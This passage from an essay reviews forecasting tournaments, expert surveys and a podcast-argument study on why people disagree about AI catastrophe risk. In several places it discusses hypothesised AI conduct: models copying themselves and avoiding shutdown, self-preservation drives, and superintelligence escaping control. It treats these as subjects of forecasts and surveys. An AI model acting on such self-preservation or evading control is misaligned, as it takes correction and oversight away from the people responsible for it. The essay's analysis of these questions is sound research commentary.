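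One score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let p be the person's current estimate of catastrophe and c the probability they give to the crux event. Let p₁ be their estimate if the event happens and p₀ their estimate if it doesn't. To be consistent, they need

p = cp₁ + (1 − c)p₀

The value of information is then

c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p)

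where D measures how far an estimate has moved from p to a new value q:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A crux scores well only if it could change the estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues compare each score with the highest possible one, the score for learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In one of their examples, Alice initially gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux event a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This crux scores only about 2% of the maximum.

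A separate score measures how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. If their estimates are p and q, their disagreement is

(p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

The score compares this figure today with its expected value once both people know the answer.

The best crux by this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would reach this conclusion, while Yael put the chance at 31.5%.

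If METR did reach it, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR didn't, Blake would fall to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR reaches the conclusion, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

On the logarithmic measure, this crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried, rather than from the two meeting in the middle.

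The best crux had so little effect for several reasons. The year 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because that alone would make today's estimate higher than 0.1%. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of.

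If the disagreement comes from starting points that have little to do with AI, learning a fact about AI in 2030 might not reduce it. A sceptic who learned that AI could copy itself could still cite the long record of slow change. Learning that it couldn't would still leave a concerned participant with the extinction of the mammoths as a reason to worry.

The camps also trusted different people. Among cruxes due by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated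 a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. In either case, colleagues could influence a forecaster's estimate without supplying any comparison.

### What the collaboration can't separate

The organisers chose the camps because they disagreed, which makes the link between comparisons and estimates look stronger than it would in a random sample. They looked for people who put the risk either below 1% or above 10%, so people with estimates in between were probably underrepresented. The effect of background is also hard to isolate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the concerned participants came through one community with its own reading list and favourite arguments. If that community shares the species comparison, its members could have picked it up there along with their estimates, and their professions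 might not have influenced either.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe themes they noticed in the discussions, but they didn't count how many people in each camp used each comparison or ask when those people had first thought of it. We therefore can't use the project to distinguish the effect link from the rationalisation link, except in the case of the one participant who lowered an estimate after learning about extinctions.

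The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate was 37% after about ten minutes on the question, but 17% after about an hour on a later version, which is lower than their starting estimate. Several concerned participants also became less worried when governments began to pay attention to AI, although the group had mostly expected new policies to make little difference.

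Rosenberg and colleagues write that they "do not know why the two groups disagree about these bigger questions", meaning why some people default to theoretical arguments and others to gradual change. They suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. They also noticed that sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, and wondered whether the groups differed in conscientiousness, but they didn't test anyone's personality.

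### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has since built a much larger panel without choosing members for their disagreement about catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. They answer new questions roughly every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the project, set out to map the full range of views on AI and the reasons for them. The panel's experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

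One LEAP question asks panelists to compare AI directly with other technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists give a probability that AI will have reached each level by 2040.

In the spring of 2026, experts thought AI would most likely resemble electricity (level 8), giving that outcome an average probability of 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which is on the scale of the arrival of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Most panelists therefore weren't committed to a single comparison.

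People's comparisons also changed. Among panelists who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely went from that of credit cards in 2025 to that of electricity in 2026. They presumably hadn't changed careers in nine months, so background alone can't explain their choice of comparison. However, the scale measures the size of AI's effects, not their danger, so someone could put AI at level 10 because they expect it to cure most diseases.

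In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first supposing that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and then that it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

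| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For 2100, the estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The two figures happen to be close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for a catastrophe of this size in 2022. Disagreement about how fast AI will advance could therefore produce a gap like the one in the tournament. But a factor of five is much smaller than the 170-fold gap that remained at the end of the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics in that project had also raised their estimates about fivefold when they imagined explosive growth.

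In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves societies less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting, much as crashes led engineers to make airliners safer. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause such a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

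Panelists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every other danger, so it is hard to imagine a future war or pandemic without it. Others treated those dangers as separate from AI, so two panelists could expect the same war but disagree about whether it counted as an AI catastrophe.

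The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits, and some panelists gave plain outside views. To forecast life satisfaction, many pointed to a worldwide average that had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and they expected it to stay flat even with rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that some panelists forecasting American life expectancy used Monaco and San Marino as evidence of what is already possible. Data on life satisfaction and life expectancy are much easier to find than data on an AI catastrophe, which may be why panelists found reference classes so readily.

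An early LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its online introduction to the panel. The two numbers can be quite different, because a person who is 60% confident of rapid progress might expect nearly everyone on the panel to agree that progress had been rapid if it happened.

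The institute's summaries group panelists' reasons by theme. They don't show how often economists mention electricity, or whether people who mention other species give higher estimates. Researchers could find out by reading the panelists' written reasons and recording every comparison they make.

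## Surveys of AI experts

Surveys require less thought than panels and tournaments, and respondents often only tick a few points on a scale. But surveys can reach thousands of AI researchers and record what work each of them does. If people's work affects how they see AI, surveys ought to show it.

### Tools and species

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the survey that comes closest to connecting experts' backgrounds, the comparisons they draw and their estimates, though it is small. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and people from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey.

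Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews about existential risk. The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". According to Field, people with the tool view see AI as comparable to other software, while people with the agent view see it as more comparable to a species.

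However, Field inferred these comparisons from the clusters. None of the nine statements mentions a species, and none of the questions in the published account called for a probability estimate. A respondent could expect AI to protect itself without thinking of mammoths. The clusters also overlap a good deal. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

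### What the occupations disagree about

Safety researchers' answers were very different from everyone else's on some statements and similar on others. These are Field's averages for four of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
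| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The averages for safety researchers probably describe only seven people. Field reports that safety researchers were 9.3% of the sample of 111, or about ten people. But the published shares for each kind of work fit a total of 86 people, eight of them in safety research, and every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, rounded). Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

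Even if one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on catastrophic risk, their average would have been 2.14, still more than a point below the academics'. The difference between academics and industry is much less certain. The industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents, and with so few, a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. So the survey doesn't show that building AI for a company leads to a different view of the risk than studying it at a university.

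The table also gives some evidence on whether comparing AI to a species explains safety researchers' greater concern. Safety researchers and academics differ by about 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and 1.6 on whether people can turn AI off, but by only half a point on whether AIs will be tools and even less on self-preservation. If safety researchers worried more because they think of AI as a species, they should differ from academics at least as much over what AI is as over how dangerous it is. However, a single statement is a crude measure of how someone thinks about AI, and seven people are too few to settle the matter.

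### Knowing the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research on it. Field asked experts how well they knew terms such as instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument that AI agents will try to stay alive and gain control. According to Field's abstract, 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

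People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The survey's conclusion nevertheless calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong. Some other contrasts look larger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of respondents knew that term well or fairly well, so the 15% represents about four people.

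Many people also seem to believe in instrumental convergence without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, more than twice the share who knew the concept fairly well.

Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each person to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the readings had no statistically significant effect.

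Field takes this as a sign that the two views are robust, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, though having each person's earlier answers makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. A simple comparison would need about 700 people per group to detect an effect as small as the 0.15 standard deviations in the cyberattack experiment. The texts also differed in author, tone and argument, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the comparisons they used.

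Some readers answered with their own comparisons. One objected to extending trends because the same reasoning, applied to Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Another said the reading resembled the books of Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing power. Both grouped AI forecasts with extrapolations that go wrong. We can't tell whether these examples led them to reject the argument or occurred to them after they had rejected it.

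### Whether worried people choose safety work

It would be hard to explain why safety researchers are more worried, even with a much larger survey of this kind. Comparing AI to a species might worry people. Learning the arguments for AI risk might change both people's comparisons and how worried they are. Or people who are already worried might go into safety work and learn its vocabulary there.

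Self-selection of this kind could produce the whole difference between the occupations. Imagine 1,000 graduates in machine learning. Two hundred are worried about AI and would give "catastrophic risks are overstated" an average of 1.5, and the other 800 would give it 3.5. Suppose 10% of the worried graduates go into safety research, compared with 0.5% of the others. The field then has 20 worried members and 4 unworried ones, with an average of

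(20 × 1.5 + 4 × 3.5) / 24 ≈ 1.8

The other 976 graduates average about 3.1. These averages are close to those Field found for safety researchers and academics, although in this example nobody's work has changed their mind.

Self-selection seems the most likely main explanation for this sample, because few people apply for an AI safety fellowship unless they already think AI might be unsafe. But someone who joins mildly worried may also become much more worried after a year among colleagues who often discuss the risks. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to survey students before they specialise and again some years later.

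### How wording changed the answers

Researchers have been asking AI experts about these risks for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in the early 2010s, who put the chance that superintelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Such an outcome could be much milder than extinction.

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

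AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of this question, so the survey also tested the effect of wording. The median answer was 5% for two versions, although only one of them limited the forecast to the next hundred years. The third version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, had a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so its figure should be the same or lower. It may be higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, as in Bordalo and colleagues' model. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. But the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the question, from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to DailyAI.

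Wording had a far larger effect on dates. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace (2022) points out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the same thing happened in 2016. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of particular jobs, such as nursing, that are hard to picture without a person, but the survey didn't record what they were thinking of.

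Differences of background mattered less than this. Respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher medians than others and expected human-level AI sooner. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. AI Impacts found that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, as Field suggests, they should have given a lower figure. But someone who has hardly considered the question may write 5% to mean "unlikely".

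Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's estimates of risk would be too high.

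AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. The 95% figure wouldn't include Dietterich, who never started. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and a tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of all nonparticipants had stayed away because of their opinions. If that is right, all of them put the risk near zero, and the other nonparticipants resemble the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. The result therefore holds up well unless the other nonparticipants, about three-quarters of everyone invited, also differ from the respondents.

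### Probabilities and worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and conceal how uncertain and varied their views are. Asking for the probability of extinction also means choosing in advance which risk matters. They cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, a single percentage would leave out how uncertain a person is, which is one of the main effects of their background.

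O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, from University College London, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations. Only 3% of the researchers who answered the question named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

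Karanam, writing for the survey team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the survey suggests they are not. That conclusion goes further than the question allows, because the survey asked for researchers' greatest worry. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The same researchers could therefore give AI Impacts a median extinction estimate of 5% and mention extinction in only 3% of their answers here. Another 4% of the answers were about alignment and control, which the team counted separately. A question that starts from catastrophe gets a very different response. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on the LEAP panel attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, on the assumption that AI progresses rapidly.

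AI Impacts says it continues to ask for probabilities because the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and because governments already act on guesses about the future, whether or not they state them. It also accepts that the numbers are rough and may not be reliable forecasts. This seems a fair defence of asking, but it gives no reason to prefer a median of 5% to one of 2% or 15%.

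Open questions are useful for studying comparisons because people can bring up their own. One researcher in the London survey was worried about how people use AI, not about a machine going rogue like HAL 9000 in *2001* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Another wanted the public to understand AI roughly as well as they understand a washing machine or a car. Surface similarity would lead us to expect these comparisons from people in most professions. But O'Donovan and colleagues chose these answers to illustrate types of worry. They sorted 3,718 answers by what people feared and didn't count the comparisons.

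### Newer views from inside the field

Field's small industry group, with an average of 3.57, tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Since then, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. The signatories chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of the industry. The statement also gives no probability, but it shows that many people who build AI take loss of control seriously.

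Laura Weidinger, one of the signatories, wrote that if AI is going to be as transformative as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to argue that society will have time to adapt, so the same comparison can support different attitudes. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, said that in her ten years of working in AI, its progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. Her reference class is clearly personal, because it consists of her own past forecasts.

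Older academics have experienced the field differently. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an AI safety event that October, attributes academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when earlier researchers' extravagant promises had given the field a bad name and researchers became more cautious, emphasising rigorous results over predictions. Academics who remember the winters may class bold claims about AI with past failures, while those who joined the field ten years ago may class sceptical claims with them instead. A survey that records only "academic" or "industry" would miss this selection effect between generations. According to the essay, academics are still a bit more cautious, but now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon.

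More recent surveys suggest considerable unease, but they ask about policy rather than probability. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 40% of researchers in the 2024 London survey opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The questions differ too much to measure a trend. A researcher might also want to slow AI down because of its effect on jobs while thinking extinction very unlikely.

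The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed another profession, American national security leaders, for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these leaders, 61% thought that the risk of AI causing a catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would set as a threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. We can infer little about their risk estimates from this, because one person's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%. Many of the leaders said they had had to revise their predictions in the previous few months. Like the LEAP panelists who moved AI up Silver's scale, they changed their minds while staying in the same profession.

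### The survey that would test all three links

No survey seems to have recorded the same people's background, the comparison they find most convincing and their estimate of the risk. Field recorded people's work and their beliefs about AI, but no probability estimates. AI Impacts recorded probability estimates and some background details, but no comparisons. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists and related their views of AI's risks and benefits to political ideology, trust in scientific authority and news habits. They found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, but the summary of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues mentions no question about comparisons. None of these surveys appears to have recorded whether people had children.

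We can't tell how much of a difference in risk estimates between occupations comes from the comparisons people use unless a survey records each person's occupation, main comparison and estimate. Suppose 80% of safety researchers and 20% of academics mainly compare AI to a species. In both occupations, people who use that comparison give an average risk estimate of 20%, and everyone else averages 5%. Safety researchers then average 17% and academics 8%, and the comparison accounts for the whole gap. But the averages would be the same if every safety researcher said 17% and every academic said 8%, whichever comparison they used, and then the comparison would explain none of the gap.

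Even a complete survey couldn't separate the effect link from the rationalisation link, but it could test the selection link fairly well, particularly if it asked about parenthood. People may choose a career in AI safety because of their views on AI, but few have children for that reason, though some might decide not to out of fear. If parents compared AI to a child more often than childless people of the same age and occupation did, self-selection would be a much less likely explanation than it is for differences between careers.

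## Comparisons in recorded debates

Surveys haven't asked AI experts which comparisons convince them, but many experts have explained their views at length on podcasts. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, revised September 2026), business school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They wanted to find exactly where opposing arguments diverge.

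### How the models took arguments apart

DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude each did every task separately. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then compared their answers and decided on the final version. The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. They then extracted from the summaries each guest's conclusions, the premises behind them, and the way the premises formed a chain.

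They sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises state how things are or were, and forecasts state how they will be. Causal premises link a cause to an effect, definitional premises state what a term covers, and evaluative premises state that something is good or bad.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, typically with four to seven premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise that the guest had not stated. In Yampolskiy's case, they added that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

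The models then labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, and compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic. Existential risk had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which made 9,182 pairs after the researchers removed pairs from the same person. A pair counted as a disagreement only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, which was true of 82% of the pairs. Finally, the models looked for the incompatible claims within each pair of chains. A clash counted as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the speakers had settled their other differences.

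Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, using output from November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. But the students compared the chains with the summaries rather than with the interviews, and didn't check where the models had located the disagreements. The only evidence for that step is the models' agreement with one another. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the clashes in the final list, and they agreed on the exact location of 60%.

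### A cat-and-mouse game and a perpetual motion machine

LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast three months apart in 2024, and Koçak and colleagues use them as an example of two people who disagree but have never debated. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun describes history as "a cat and mouse game" in which every advance meets a countermeasure. He expects that if a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it like a spam filter.

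Yampolskiy also talks about computer security, but to make the opposite point. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and credit card and moves on, whereas humanity gets only one chance with an existential risk. The two comparisons differ in how much harm a failure does. A filter that stops 99.9% of attacks is excellent if the rest are a nuisance, but not if a single one could be fatal.

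The models found seven clashes between the two chains and classed three as roots. One was a disagreement about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Another was a causal disagreement about whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible. The third, which they classed as factual, was about whether the history of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no second chance.

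That last source of disagreement is about which reference class to use. LeCun puts AI among past technologies, and Yampolskiy objects that people could recover when those technologies failed. Fridman raised a harder case with LeCun, pointing out that it mattered a great deal who got nuclear weapons first. LeCun replied that AI will progress continuously and that rivals copy each advance quickly. As an example, he said others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, within three months.

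The models didn't class the clash between LeCun's turbojet and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine as a root disagreement, because they judged that it would disappear if the two men agreed about how AI will develop. If so, each man's best-known comparison follows from his forecast, and refuting it would change little. This fits the rationalisation link, but the classification concerns logic, not how either man reached his view. LeCun could have learned to expect gradual progress from the history of turbojets.

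Their decision to class the forecast as a root is also questionable. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people might do a good job of controlling GPT-5, 6 and 7, and "can definitely keep up for a while", but not indefinitely. He doesn't deny that progress could be gradual, but he thinks that even gradual progress eventually leads to a system nobody can control. Both men's statements about the pace of progress could be true, so they don't seem to meet the study's own test for a clash.

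### Disagreements about causes and the future

To see which types of premise are most prone to disagreement, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two chains. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's chains contain 23 premises in total: 12 factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definitional. Factual premises make up 52% of the total and forecasts 13%, but each type accounts for a third of the root disagreements.

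The same pattern appears across the whole debate about existential risk, and more strongly in the debate about jobs.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk: actual | Existential risk: expected | Jobs: actual | Jobs: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
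| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Guests who disagree about extinction therefore disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and less about present facts or values. Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts produced similar evidence. The low share of factual disagreements is less surprising given that people who want to persuade an audience build much of their argument on facts that nobody will dispute, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion.

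None of the five types is a comparison. The models classified LeCun's turbojet comparison under facts and Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine" under definitions, so the table doesn't show what share of disagreements came from comparisons.

### Whether AI is designed or emerges

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group arguments that rely on the same causal story. They then sorted the groups by hand and concluded that the central disagreement about extinction is whether AI is designed or emerges. One side sees AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what anyone foresaw. This is the researchers' interpretation, but it fits the comparisons well. Engineers design turbojets, whereas nobody designed the human taste for sugar and a tiger cub's keeper doesn't choose its instincts.

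The most common pessimistic scenario, described by 12 speakers, was a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushing humanity aside. Ten optimists saw no believable path to superintelligence in the near future, and five argued that AI won't threaten anyone because it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

A forecaster can put present and future AI on different sides of this divide. LeCun, for instance, expects engineers to be able to control future AI but not today's language models. His optimism therefore depends on a change in how companies build AI. Someone who expects companies to keep training language models could accept his turbojet comparison and still be worried.

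A few arguments rest on comparisons that rarely come up elsewhere. One optimist pointed out that science also improves itself, yet needs exponentially more resources to make linear progress, and expected the same of self-improving AI. Four speakers described an uprising like those in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. Two others thought people fear AI only because of such stories.

### Whether past job creation will repeat

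In the debate about jobs, the reference class is much easier to find. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs, and people found others. Eight of the podcast's guests expected the same to happen with AI. Two argued that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates because it affects everything more deeply than earlier technologies did. Yampolskiy expected AI to eliminate all jobs within a generation.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls that NASA still needed human computers into the 1960s, two decades after the first electronic ones. The machines eliminated the job, but this was a tiny part of their effect on the workforce. An optimist can treat this case as typical, but a pessimist can reply that electronic computers left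 people plenty of other mental work to move to, and that AI may not.

The record also depends on the period considered. Real wages in Britain stagnated or fell for roughly the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, while factory owners grew richer. Employment and pay rose over two centuries, but many of the workers who lived through the change never benefited. Electricity, the favourite precedent for slow adoption, is a poor precedent for effects on employment, because electric motors in factories mainly replaced steam engines rather than workers.

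Koçak and colleagues think the debate about jobs is the easiest to resolve, because evidence will keep arriving. In one pair, they contrast the economist Paul Krugman, who didn't see robots taking all our jobs, with the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who in 2019 expected modest losses for five years and rapid losses after that. Fortune (2026) reported LeCun's doubts about mass job losses alongside some encouraging figures. In the class of 2025, 77% of American graduates found work within three months, up from 63.3% a year earlier, and unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. These figures count slightly against Lee's timing, but he was thinking mostly of routine work such as data entry and telesales, which graduates' job searches may not reflect.

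Better data would not settle every dispute about jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, a hedge fund founder, both told Fridman that machines will eliminate jobs. They differed on whether the gains would spread without government help, and on whether a change that benefits people on average is an emergency if it harms many of them. The models classed two of the four root disagreements between Altman and Dalio as evaluative.

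### Profession and private reasons

Koçak and colleagues tested whether guests' professions predicted their attitudes, with all AI topics combined. People from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. If academics reached pessimistic and neutral conclusions equally often on some topic, the study's estimates imply that 36% of industry leaders' conclusions in those two categories would be pessimistic, compared with 31% for technical staff in industry and 72% for people in the media and creative work.

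These differences are clearer than the one between academics and industry in Field's small survey, but they concern attitudes rather than comparisons. Koçak and colleagues didn't report whether executives mention past technologies more often than academics do. Executives also have products to sell, and Fridman chooses his guests, so a gap between the professions on his podcast may not exist in the professions as a whole. The study's data are public, so somebody could count each profession's comparisons. They would have to return to the transcripts to see who raised each one, since Fridman, for example, brought up nuclear weapons with LeCun.

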